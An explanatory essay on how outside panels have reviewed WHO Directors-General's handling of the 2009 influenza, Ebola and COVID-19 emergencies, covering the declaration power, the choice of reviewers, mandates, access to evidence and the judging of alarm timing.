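# Independent reviews of how heads of international organizations handled emergencies

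## What these reviews examine and why they exist

An international organization is a body that governments set up by treaty and run together. These governments, called member states, meet in an assembly, usually once a year, and a smaller board handles business between meetings. The staff works under an executive head, most often called the director-general or secretary-general. The executive head ordinarily carries out the member states' decisions, but in an emergency may have to act for days or weeks before they can decide.

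In a post-crisis review, people outside an organization's chain of command examine how the organization and its head acted during the crisis. The best documented reviews are those of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Outside experts examined its conduct after the influenza pandemic of 2009, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and COVID-19. Any organization that relies on one person to make urgent decisions could use similar reviews. That would include a joint AI laboratory, a proposed frontier AI laboratory that several states would own and govern, because its director might also have to act before the governments could meet.

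The WHO reviews were formally about rules and institutions. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) lists three objectives for the committee on the 2009 pandemic: to assess how the rules on outbreaks had worked, to assess the global response, including WHO's role, and to draw lessons for the next pandemic. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) had to examine all aspects of WHO's response. According to WHO's summary, the brief of a later committee on COVID-19 ranged from outbreak alerts and information-sharing to the working methods of WHO's own expert advisers. None of the three briefs singled out the Director-General, but the reviewers still had to consider the Director-General's conduct because the rules give that person alone the most consequential decision.

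### The power to declare an emergency

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules under which states report outbreaks to WHO. They also provide for a formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), or international health emergency for short. This is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The World Health Assembly, WHO's yearly meeting of member states, set the current wording in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). That wording has applied since 19 September 2025, according to WHO, and adds a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency.

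Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an emergency exists, but must first consult the state where the outbreak is happening. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of experts, what to recommend to governments. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether there is an emergency. In both cases the committee only advises, and the Director-General "shall make the final determination" under Article 49. The affected state may present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting to do so.

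The Regulations require the Director-General to consider five things: information from the state, a decision chart annexed to the Regulations, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic. They don't specify how much weight to give each one, so two competent people could go through the same list on the same day and reach different decisions, which matters when a panel concludes that one of them was wrong.

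The committee is also a weaker check on the Director-General than its name suggests. The Director-General picks its members, mostly from a roster that he or she has appointed, calls its meetings and sets the agenda. The committee does elect its own chair, and the Director-General must send its views to all states along with the decision, so any overruling is public. But nothing forces a Director-General to call a meeting early. Margaret Chan, Director-General from 2007 to 2017, convened the committee nine times on Middle East respiratory syndrome without declaring an emergency, and did not convene it on Ebola before August 2014, as Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) pointed out.

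Chan acted on the committee's advice when she declared the Ebola emergency on 8 August 2014, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*. In May 2026, Ebola disease caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By contrast with Chan, her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international health emergency on 17 May, before the committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that he knew of eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala with no apparent link to each other.

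Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May, before the committee had met, and told the Health Assembly that no Director-General had done this before. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reported that he defended the decision under Article 12, saying that he had consulted both health ministers and was worried by the scale and speed of the epidemic. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The journalist Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, reported that its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said it aimed to support the decision and to decide whether there was an emergency, which is an odd pair of tasks for an adviser. The committee's advice is also one of the five things that a Director-General must consider, and Tedros could not have considered it on 17 May. Perhaps the duty applies only once there is advice to consider, but the Regulations do not settle the point.

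### What a declaration sets in motion

A declaration allows WHO to share with all states reports that it otherwise had to hold back, but it does not order anyone to act. WHO can offer the affected countries further assistance and coordinate the response if they accept, and since the 2024 amendments it must also work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and equipment. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments and lapse after three months unless he or she extends them.

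The recommendations of 22 May 2026 in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) show how broad such advice can be. They asked the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers at every airport, port and land crossing, and to follow each contact of a confirmed or probable case for 21 days. They did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or turn travellers away. They asked all states to report to WHO every quarter on what they had done. WHO (2026) was still updating the recommendations in November.

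Governments can ignore this advice, and in 2014 many did. The declaration that August brought in money, but it also led many countries to restrict travel and trade more than WHO had recommended, according to the Ebola panel's first report, *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (WHO, 2015). The affected countries then had trouble getting staff and supplies. Because a declaration can hurt the people it is supposed to help, a Director-General may have a good reason to hesitate. Directors-General have faced criticism both for overreacting and for acting too late. After 2009, critics accused WHO of inventing a pandemic to benefit industry. In 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that WHO had been "a little late" to identify the Ebola outbreak. Tedros attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of who does what under the Regulations.

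### Why the ordinary checks reach it poorly

International organizations and their senior officials have immunity from national courts for what they do in office, unless the organization waives it. This has the sensible purpose of stopping any single government from pressuring WHO through its own judges, but it leaves an airline or a bereaved family with a grievance about the timing of a declaration no realistic prospect of a hearing. The Regulations do not provide for such a hearing either. Two states in a dispute over the Regulations can go to arbitration, but Article 56 sends a dispute between WHO and a state to the Health Assembly, a political body in which that state has a vote.

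Elections are too infrequent to hold a Director-General accountable for how they handled an emergency. The Assembly appoints the Director-General for five years and can renew the appointment once. A decision made in a single week of the first year may be four years old by the next vote, when members judge it alongside the rest of the candidate's record. A Director-General in a second term, as Chan was when Ebola broke out, faces no further vote.

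That leaves supervision by the member states between elections. They have the authority and can meet quickly when they want to, as when the Executive Board held a special session on Ebola in January 2015. But they may share the fault. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel insisted that WHO consists of its member states as well as its staff. It reported that nearly a quarter of the member states had broken the Regulations with travel bans and other extra measures. The Regulations also require states to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks. By November 2014, 64 states said they had done so, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not said where they stood. Member states had also refused for years to let their regular contributions to WHO rise, even with inflation.

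Governments in that position are poor judges of an executive head. They have a motive to blame the head for everything, but also a motive to ask no questions, in case the answers implicate them. Outside reviewers are useful because they have less of a record to defend, but the governments still receive the report and decide what to do with it.

### Accountability and reform

People who call for a review after a crisis often want both accountability and reform without distinguishing between them. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Reform means a lasting change in rules, funding, structure or behaviour. A review can produce either without the other, and WHO's first two reviews roughly illustrate the two cases.

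The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011) records that Chan responded in person to the influenza pandemic committee's draft on 28 March 2011. She attributed the weaknesses it had identified to "larger systemic difficulties" and took the draft to have cleared WHO of faking a pandemic, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). This accountability was limited because the committee could question and judge her, but any consequences were up to the member states. Little reform followed. Four years later, the Ebola panel found that governments and WHO had not fully implemented the committee's recommendations, and thought the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if they had.

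The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel described its assessment as "a learning exercise for everyone concerned". In its first report, the panel acknowledged that individuals might bear some responsibility, then turned to structural causes. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that the final report blamed no individuals at WHO. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, served out her term. But the panel had urged WHO to merge its separate units for outbreaks and humanitarian emergencies, and in 2016 WHO created a single Health Emergencies Programme. Someone commissioning a review should therefore decide early whether reforming the organization matters more than holding its head to account. Staff will probably speak more freely to reviewers who are not looking for a culprit, but such reviewers give member states little evidence to use if they later want to act against the head.

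### Who carries out the reviews

Review bodies come in four kinds:

- A one-off panel exists for a single crisis and has its own mandate and members, like the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel.
- A review committee provided for in a treaty has a lasting legal basis but new members each time; the IHR Review Committee, whose members the Director-General appoints, examines how the Regulations worked and advises the Director-General.
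- A permanent evaluator is a standing office or committee that reviews an organization's performance again and again, such as the WHO Evaluation Office.
- An investigation of named persons asks whether particular officials did wrong, as Paul Volcker's inquiry into the UN's oil-for-food programme did with Secretary-General Kofi Annan in 2004 and 2005.

These bodies overlap. The Evaluation Office supported the Ebola panel's work in 2015. After the panel finished, WHO announced that an IHR Review Committee would meet that August, where member states could discuss the panel's recommendations. In April 2015 the UN Secretary-General had set up his own panel on how the world responds to outbreaks. Its report, *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), covered much more than WHO.

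WHO went through five main outside reviews between 2010 and 2021. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), chaired by former Oxfam GB chief executive Barbara Stocking (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel 8 May 2015 [First Report]* (2015)), published its final report on 7 July. The treaty-based committee on Ebola reported a year later, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). Another IHR Review Committee, whose report WHO (2021) sent to the Health Assembly, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response then reported on COVID-19 within weeks of each other. The Independent Panel was a one-off body, but some of its members were still campaigning for its proposals in late 2026.

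| Crisis | Review body | Chair | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | IHR Review Committee | Harvey Fineberg | 5 May 2011 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | Barbara Stocking | 8 May 2015 (first report), 7 July 2015 (final report) |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | IHR Review Committee | Didier Houssin | 13 May 2016 |
| COVID-19 | IHR Review Committee | Lothar Wieler | 30 April 2021 |
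| COVID-19 | Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response | Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark | May 2021 |

These reviews follow the same order in every organization. First, the member states or the head commission the review and settle who the reviewers are, what they may ask, and which documents and people they have access to. The reviewers then establish what the head knew at each point and judge whether the decisions were reasonable given that knowledge. Next, the member states decide what consequences, if any, the head should face. Follow-up comes last and takes longest, because someone has to keep checking, for years if necessary, whether the organization and its member states have carried out the recommendations.

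## Commissioning a review: timing, members, mandate and access to evidence

WHO and its member states set the terms of each review from scratch, and the Director-General whose conduct was at issue always had a large say in them.

### Who asks for the review, and when

Margaret Chan proposed the form of the influenza review herself. In January 2010 the Executive Board asked her how to assess the response to the pandemic and approved her suggestion of an IHR Review Committee, according to the remit that WHO published with the committee's report. The Health Assembly had already called for a first review of the Regulations by May 2010. The committee first met in April 2010 and reported thirteen months later.

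A head who proposes a review has more or less promised in public to cooperate with it, which has some value. But she also gets to choose the kind of review. In this case, she proposed one whose members she would appoint herself, and the Board accepted this.

Governments initiated the Ebola review. At its special session, the Executive Board adopted resolution EBSS3.R1, asking the Director-General to commission an interim assessment by outside experts and have it ready for the Health Assembly in May. Chan set up the panel in early March. It first met on 30 March and delivered a first report on 8 May, before visiting the three worst-hit countries. In that report, which WHO sent to the Assembly, the panel admitted that it did not yet understand why warnings between about May and July 2014 had failed to bring an adequate response. It still recommended that governments strengthen WHO's emergency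 work instead of creating a new agency, because it wanted the Assembly to start reform at once.

That was a reasonable trade-off if the aim was reform, since the Assembly would not meet again for a year. It would have been a poor one if the aim had been to judge Chan, because a panel cannot fairly say who was responsible for a delay until it has worked out the cause. The final report followed in July, four months after Chan had set up the panel.

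The whole Health Assembly asked for the COVID-19 review in resolution WHA73.1 of May 2020, giving the review the broadest political backing that WHO can offer. Governments asked Tedros to begin "at the earliest appropriate moment", which left him to decide when that was. He announced the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response in July, and it first met on 17 September.

None of the reviewers waited for the emergency to end before starting. The Ebola panel had hoped that the epidemic would be over by the time it finished, but new cases were still appearing in Guinea and Sierra Leone. Starting early lets reviewers reach people before they forget things or change jobs, and it may improve the response itself. In its *Program of Work* (2020), the Independent Panel on COVID-19 kept open the possibility of advising on "course corrections". But during an emergency, the staff who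 know most about the decisions have the least time to explain them.

All three reviews were timed to the yearly Assembly in May, regardless of the state of the evidence. Commissioners could reduce this problem by asking for a quick report on urgent fixes and a slower one on the head's decisions, with a deadline that allows for interviews and field visits. The Ebola panel wrote two reports, but the second came only two months after the first.

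Member states could also make reviews automatic, for example by starting one within a fixed time of every declared international health emergency. Nobody would then have to accuse the head of anything to get a review, and the head could not delay it. The drawback would be some unnecessary reviews of emergencies that were handled well, although these might be useful for comparison.

### Who picks the reviewers

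Chan chose the members of the influenza committee from the Regulations' roster of experts and other WHO expert bodies. They were unpaid and none worked for WHO, according to CIDRAP News' *Expert panel begins review of WHO's pandemic response*. Each state that is party to the Regulations is entitled to have one expert included on the roster at its request, according to WHO's *IHR Expert Roster*. A Director-General can therefore use the roster to find experts quickly and from every region, though most will already have some connection with WHO or a health ministry.

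Many of the committee's members had been involved in the response they were reviewing. Going by the posts listed in WHO's *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011), 17 of the 25 members who remained in March 2011 worked for health ministries or public health agencies. Arlene King had led the pandemic response in Ontario, Mahmudur Rahman in Bangladesh, and Palanitina Tupuimatagi-Toelupe in Samoa. Tupuimatagi-Toelupe was also an alternate member of WHO's Executive Board. Such officials know how a ministry responds to a WHO alarm, but one who has spent a year defending vaccine purchases at home has a reason to find that the alarm was justified. The committee did not assess individual countries, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

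The most awkward member was John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee that had advised Chan during the pandemic. He was one of four members who resigned during the review, and the review committee's report also lists him as a witness. Two members had already withdrawn by July 2010 because of their links to WHO's response, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* (2010). Chan had told the review committee in April that WHO had been "especially vigilant" about conflicts of interest, but a comparison of the committee's members with her advisers should have identified Mackenzie's conflict.

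Because the pool of candidates is small, the same people often serve on more than one review. Preben Aavitsland, a Norwegian epidemiologist, sat on the influenza committee and again on the IHR Review Committee that Tedros convened in 2020. One of the later committee's two tasks was to find out what had happened to earlier committees' recommendations, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). Aavitsland was therefore checking on advice he had helped write. He presumably understood it better than most people, but he was not a neutral judge of its quality.

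The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had only six members. Besides Barbara Stocking, they were the head of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's biomedical research institute, the head of Nigeria's Ebola operations centre, a Philippine consultant on disasters, and two professors of public health. A panel that small can agree on a text quickly, and this one needed only three meetings. The panel's annex on its membership gives each member's post but does not explain how Chan chose them.

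Tedros gave up part of this power in 2020. After informal consultations with member states and other leaders, he picked Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, as co-chairs. The co-chairs then chose the other 11 members from more than 120 names, many suggested by governments, according to the Independent Panel's *Questions and Answers*. KFF Health News' *Panel Will Review WHO's Pandemic Response; Globe Passes 26M Cases* noted that one of them, Joanne Liu, had been an outspoken critic of WHO.

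Letting the chairs choose the members keeps the head of the organization out of the selection, but the chairs can still choose people with something to defend. The co-chairs chose Precious Matsoso, who had chaired the committee that oversees WHO's emergencies programme, so the review covered some of her own work. They also chose Zhong Nanshan, the director of a national research centre in China, where the outbreak had begun.

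### Can the head appoint the judges?

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that the head under review appointed the reviewers, or at least the people who chose them. Even without picking friends, a head can benefit by choosing cautious people, or people who hope to work with the organization again. The objection is strongest for the Ebola panel, because Chan set it up, the WHO Evaluation Office supported its work, and one of the main questions was why she had declared the emergency so late.

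When the head of an organization appoints the reviewers, even an accurate report in the head's favour also loses credibility. While the influenza committee was at work, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly endorsed a report critical of WHO, and the medical journal *BMJ* questioned links between WHO's advisers and drug companies. The committee heard from Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who had been instrumental in the Council of Europe report, and from the *BMJ*'s editor, Fiona Godlee. But because Chan had appointed the committee, it was badly placed to persuade such critics that she had done nothing wrong. In 2020, Devex's *Here's what we know so far about the COVID-19 independent panel* reported that health experts were again stressing that the new panel had to be independent of WHO.

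WHO's record gives limited support to the argument that the practice saves time. One person can fill a panel in days, while more than 190 governments could argue about the seats for months. But at least a month passed between the Executive Board's Ebola resolution and the creation of the panel, and more than three months passed between WHA73.1 and the announcement of the COVID-19 panel's full membership, which was time enough for a few Board members to agree on a chair.

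Tedros relied on the standing of his co-chairs. "I cannot imagine two more strong-minded, independent leaders," he said, according to The Bush Chicken's *Former President Sirleaf promises impartiality in WHO's independent review*. Sirleaf, a former president with a Nobel prize, had little to fear from a Director-General and would have lost a lot by signing a whitewash. But this safeguard works only when the head chooses well, and the same rule would let a head with something to hide choose less independent co-chairs.

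The co-chairs of the COVID-19 panel hired their own secretariat, headed by Anders Nordström, Sweden's global health ambassador. This mattered because members of such panels are busy and meet every few weeks, so the secretariat decides much of what they read and drafts much of what they sign. The panel was funded from WHO's assessed contributions, the regular dues of its member states, and accepted no other money or help in kind.

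The panel was less independent in one area, though. According to a footnote in the Independent Panel's *Terms of Reference* (2020), it planned to rely mainly on the IHR Review Committee for its work on how the Regulations had functioned, including the rules for raising the alarm. Tedros had appointed that committee's members.

Chan set up the Ebola panel, yet it called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable". This is the best evidence against the objection, and it shows that appointment by the head does not guarantee a soft report. It is harder to tell whether such an appointment makes a soft report more likely, because nobody knows what reviewers appointed by someone else would have written about Chan personally.

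Appointers other than the head under review have interests too. The UN Secretary-General's panel, chaired by President Jakaya Kikwete of Tanzania, was independent of WHO Director-General Margaret Chan. But the Secretary-General had championed the UN's emergency mission for Ebola, and the Stocking panel advised against using that model again. Governments choose the members of WHO's Executive Board, and those governments may have ignored warnings or closed borders.

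A workable compromise would change how the chair is chosen but keep the rest of the 2020 procedure. A few Board members from countries only marginally involved in the crisis would choose the chair from a published list of nominees. The head could object to a nominee only by naming a conflict of interest. The chair would then pick the other members and the staff, as Clark and Sirleaf did.

### What the mandate asks

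The terms of reference split the Ebola panel's broad brief into six tasks. The panel had to:

- assess what WHO's headquarters, regional offices and country offices were responsible for, and how this changed over time;
- assess how WHO used its tools, above all the Regulations and its internal Emergency Response Framework, before and during the outbreak;
- judge the timeliness, appropriateness, scale and effectiveness of WHO's actions;
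- assess WHO's contribution to the wider UN effort;
- identify strengths, weaknesses and lessons;
- make recommendations, including on the creation of a contingency fund.

The third task did the most to bring the Director-General's conduct into the review, because reviewers who have to judge timeliness must establish when events happened and can then ask who could have acted at the time. The last task is odd because it named a remedy, a contingency fund, before the panel had examined the problem. The fund may well have been a good idea, but a commissioner who already has a remedy in mind should not write it into the terms of reference.

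In WHA73.1, the World Health Assembly asked for a review of "the actions of WHO and their timelines", the Regulations, WHO's other tools and its part in the UN effort. The co-chairs drafted the detailed terms, member states commented, and the panel confirmed the text at its first meeting. This gave the reviewers much more control over their questions than the influenza committee had, whose remit grew out of Chan's own proposal. They used that control to add the economic and social effects of pandemics and an analysis of future threats to health.

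A broad mandate helps a panel get the attention of presidents and finance ministers, who can do things that health ministers can't, but it also takes up time. The Independent Panel planned to spend most of its effort on an accurate chronology, yet none of the 15 expert round tables listed in its *COVID-19* (2021) was about the early alarm. They dealt with subjects such as vaccines, human rights, digital tools and the experience of mayors. The IHR Review Committee working alongside it was asked only how the Regulations had functioned and what had happened to earlier recommendations. That was more manageable, but a committee with such a brief can't easily trace a delay to causes in WHO's budget or office politics.

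When a mandate does not mention individuals, the chair decides how to treat them. Harvey Fineberg told reporters in July 2010 that his committee wanted to draw lessons, not assign blame. The three objectives in his remit neither required nor ruled out that choice. Governments that want to judge the head afterwards should ask in the mandate what the head knew on each date, what options were open, and whether the decision was reasonable given that information. They should also say whether the answers could count against the head, so that witnesses know what they are taking part in.

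### What evidence the reviewers can see

The three main reviews had very different amounts of time and help.

| | Influenza committee, 2010–11 | Ebola panel, 2015 | COVID-19 panel, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 at the end, after four resignations | 6 | 13 |
| Working time | about 13 months | about 4 months | about 8 months |
| Interviews | more than 50 named outside witnesses, plus WHO staff | no total given | "dozens", plus more than 50 briefings |
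| Secretariat | 19 named people under Nick Drager | support from WHO's Evaluation Office | its own, 15 named people under Anders Nordström |
| Budget | not found | not found | paid from WHO's assessed contributions; amount not found |
| Access to WHO documents | "unfettered", with non-disclosure agreements for confidential legal papers | "unfettered", with non-disclosure agreements for confidential papers | full access promised, with requests through a repository |

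The promises of access look generous but are hard to check. The Ebola panel described its access in almost the same words as the influenza committee had four years earlier, including the sentence about asking the secretariat for clarifications, so the wording appears to have been copied from one report into the next. According to both texts, WHO staff answered "many" of the reviewers' questions. Neither text mentions requests that WHO turned down, so a reader cannot tell whether the staff answered all the important ones.

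Co-chairs Clark and Sirleaf announced in September 2020 that they would have access to any WHO documents, materials and emails they needed. Emails are especially useful in a review because they show when a warning reached someone and who else saw it. The panel sent its requests to WHO through a repository, and WHO staff helped with them. The weakness of a request system is that reviewers have to know or guess that a document exists. They should therefore start with records that point to other documents, such as the head's diary, the agendas of crisis meetings and the distribution lists of situation reports.

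Even a panel with full access to evidence may adopt the organization's view of events. WHO staff wrote briefing notes for the influenza committee on subjects including the pandemic phases and the measurement of severity, while critics were accusing WHO of having changed its definition of a pandemic. The committee needed the explanations and could question the staff who wrote them, but it would have been safer for its own secretariat to write the notes on anything in dispute.

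Reviewers also have to decide how much to do in public. The influenza committee took testimony in sessions open to governments, non-governmental organizations and journalists, but deliberated in private. It published its draft conclusions before its last meeting so that governments and others could comment. The COVID-19 panel met in private but published summaries soon after each meeting. It also held six public webinars and received more than 100 written submissions, according to the Independent Panel (2021).

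Open hearings let outsiders judge whether the reviewers asked the obvious questions. But a WHO official is unlikely to criticize the Director-General in front of the press, and the Ebola panel found that staff spoke "informally and openly" in its conversations with them. It makes sense to hear governments, companies and critics in public and the organization's staff in private.

### Working without the power to compel

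The mandates gave the reviewers no power to make WHO officials answer questions or governments hand over files, and set no penalty for false answers, so the reviewers relied on voluntary cooperation. The Director-General could tell WHO staff to cooperate, which meant that the reviewers depended on the person under review for access to WHO's evidence. Each government decided for itself whether to cooperate.

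According to the panel's first report, very few of the governments that restricted travel and trade beyond WHO's advice during the Ebola epidemic told WHO they had done so, and few gave reasons when WHO asked. Since most of these governments did not explain their restrictions even under binding rules, a review panel with no legal powers can hardly expect them to share their internal records.

Reviewers can still learn a lot by asking. The COVID-19 panel thanked several hundred people, including Shi Zhengli, a coronavirus researcher at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, for contributing to interviews, round tables and webinars. But willing witnesses choose what to tell, and a panel with no access to their records has trouble checking what they say.

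As a result, the record contains much more evidence from inside the organization than from national governments. This can be unfair to the head. Suppose a Director-General delays a declaration for a week because a health minister called to beg for time. WHO's files will show the delay, but the best evidence of the pressure may be in the ministry. The same gap can also protect a head who invents such a call. Reviewers should say which evidence they lacked and who held it, and state their findings about the head with correspondingly less certainty.

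Commissioners can partly make up for reviewers' lack of power to compel evidence. Member states could promise, in the resolution that sets up the review, to answer written questions by a fixed date. The reviewers could then publish a list of the governments and officials who did not reply, which takes little effort and is embarrassing enough to have some effect. The Board, not the head, should instruct staff to cooperate and protect them from retaliation. Retired officials are also worth finding early because they no longer depend on the head for a promotion or a contract.

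### Signs of a weak set-up

An outsider can spot most weaknesses from public documents in the first few weeks, long before there is a report to read. These are the main warning signs:

- The head chose the chair, and nobody has published the other candidates or the reasons for the choice.
- A reviewer advised the head during the crisis, or ran part of the response. Published declarations of interest, which the influenza committee included in its report, make this easier to check, but they are more useful before the work starts.
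- The deadline falls before the reviewers can visit the places where the emergency happened.
- The terms of reference are full of topics such as coordination and communication but do not mention any decision or date.
- The organization's own staff write the background papers or the draft report.
- The reviewers announce full access to documents but have no plan to publish what they asked for and did not get.
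- Nobody will say how much money the reviewers have or who can cut it off.

One or two of these signs are common and may only reflect haste. The worrying combination is a chair picked by the head, staff who answer to the head, and no record of refused requests for evidence. With all three, an outsider cannot tell whether a review that cleared the head was thorough or never saw the evidence.

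## Judging whether the head raised the alarm at the right time

Reviewers have to decide whether the head raised the alarm too early, too late or at a defensible moment. WHO's outside reviewers defended the timing of its influenza alarm in 2009 but condemned the timing of its Ebola alarm in 2014. They thought the conditions for a COVID-19 alarm had probably existed eight days before WHO raised it. None of the reviewers set out a full method for reaching these verdicts, and this weakens some of the verdicts.

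### How to judge a decision made in an emergency

A fair judgement takes four steps:

1. Reconstruct what the head knew, or could easily have found out, on each date.
2. List what the head could have done on that date.
3. State the standard for judging the choice.
4. Estimate what an earlier or later decision would have changed.

The reconstruction should rest on documents written at the time, because witnesses who know how an epidemic ended tend to remember having seen it coming. It should also include the other emergencies that competed for the head's attention. Messages about Ebola look much more conspicuous when read alone than they did in 2014, when they arrived among many others. During the Ebola epidemic, WHO was also dealing with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), polio and two strains of bird flu, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel. The UN had top-level humanitarian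 emergencies in the Central African Republic, Iraq, South Sudan and Syria.

Selecting messages in this way is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. The bias also affects the standard reviewers apply, because after a disaster people assume somebody must have been careless. The Independent Panel admitted its judgements on COVID-19 benefited from hindsight, but admitting this doesn't correct the bias. Reviewers can check for it better by keeping the facts known on the day and imagining the opposite outcome. If they would have praised the same decision after a mild epidemic, they are judging the head's luck.

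The list of options matters because a head can usually do something between staying silent and raising a full alarm. A Director-General can hold a press conference, alert all governments through WHO's information system for outbreaks, call the Emergency Committee or declare an emergency. These steps cause very different amounts of disruption, so reviewers should ask why the head did not take the least disruptive one that would have helped.

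Reviewers can judge the timing of an alarm by a reasonableness standard or a precautionary one. Under a reasonableness standard, a decision passes if a competent head with the same information could have made it, even if others would have chosen differently. Delay is harder to justify under a precautionary standard, which holds that the head should act before there is proof when the possible harm is grave.

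Suppose that missing a real emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless alarm. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, and a needless alarm does 1 unit of harm, then the expected harm is 20p from waiting and 1 − p from raising the alarm. Raising the alarm does less expected harm when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). At exactly that threshold, an average of 20 out of 21 alarms would be needless. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but anyone who holds a head to a precautionary standard has to accept some needless alarms.

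All three reviews favoured precaution. Many member states told the influenza committee that it was better to err on the side of safety when the harm could be serious. The Ebola panel supported a "no-regrets" policy, under which WHO commits staff and money at the start of an emergency even if it later turns out to need less. This approach is easier to accept for staff and money than for a declaration, because WHO and its donors pay for surplus staff, while the country with the outbreak suffers from any travel bans that follow a declaration. The Regulations' own aims can also conflict, since they are meant to stop the spread of disease while avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade.

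The hardest step is estimating what would have changed if the head had raised the alarm on a different date, and reviewers often skip it. If governments would have ignored an earlier alarm, the head may have decided badly without doing much harm. Reviewers should then report both the bad decision and its limited effect, because readers need the first to judge the head and the second to see what needs reform.

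### 2009: did WHO overreact to influenza?

WHO used two alarms in 2009: the international health emergency under the Regulations, and a separate scale of influenza phases that ended with Phase 6, a full pandemic. Chan's announcement of Phase 6 in June drew the gravest accusation, because it triggered some countries' advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers. Some commentators claimed that WHO had rushed the announcement to enrich those companies. Others said that it had vastly overstated the danger. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly and the *BMJ* had aired such suspicions, which made them more respectable.

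In a report that WHO sent to the Health Assembly, the influenza committee responded to the accusation of corruption by saying it "found no evidence of malfeasance". It rejected the claim of commercial influence for two reasons. The committee had questioned WHO staff, expert advisers and company representatives and read internal and external documents, and it found no attempt by companies to influence advice or decisions. It also pointed out that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions of the world.

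The timing argument is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on witnesses being honest. An organization that wanted to trigger vaccine contracts would have declared Phase 6 as soon as its definition allowed. But the argument only rules out a rush, and does little to show whether companies had influenced the earlier planning that tied contracts to a WHO phase. The committee's failure to find evidence is also only as convincing as its search, which relied on what company representatives chose to tell it.

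WHO had also made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the pandemic. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO considered serious enough to exclude them. WHO published the names and the declared interests only on 10 August 2010, when the pandemic was over. *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled* (Zarocostas, 2011), a report in the *BMJ*, led with WHO's failure to manage these conflicts and gave the finding on commercial influence second. Outsiders could not judge the risk from these conflicts while WHO withheld the names, although a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone gave bad advice.

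On the accusation of exaggeration, the committee wrote that "reasonable criticism can be based only on what was known at the time". It cited a study of 899 people in hospital with the virus in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009. Fifty-eight became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The virus was affecting young people unusually severely. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, several times higher than later estimates of the real toll.

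These figures support the committee's view that the danger was uncertain, but they are weaker evidence of what Chan knew in June. The Mexican study covered patients admitted until a few days before Phase 6, so she probably had only partial figures. The American scenario came out two months after her decision. The committee also cited an estimate, made after the pandemic, that 87% of US deaths were among people under 65. A review that excludes later evidence that the virus was mild should also exclude later evidence that it was serious.

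The Mexican figures are also limited because they cover only people ill enough to go to hospital, and the vast majority of infected people never needed to. A reviewer should ask whether WHO's experts knew how incomplete the data were and whether they told Chan. The committee did criticize WHO for lacking a consistent, understandable way to describe severity.

*WHO's learned nothing from the swine-flu panic?* disputes the committee's reliance on what was known at the time. It argues that WHO had spent years preparing the world for a devastating emergency and should have foreseen how people would interpret its messages. Chan had described the outbreak as "a threat to the whole of humanity". The article's criticism does not rely on hindsight. The committee partly conceded the point about expectations by tracing the response to a decade of planning for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of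 people with confirmed infections. Officials who had prepared for H5N1 were likely to expect the worst of H1N1.

Even so, the decision to declare Phase 6 was sound. WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a virus had spread, and by June this one met it. Waiting to learn how deadly the virus was would not have helped much, because that remained uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine. If Chan had postponed the announcement until the danger was clear, vaccine might have arrived too late.

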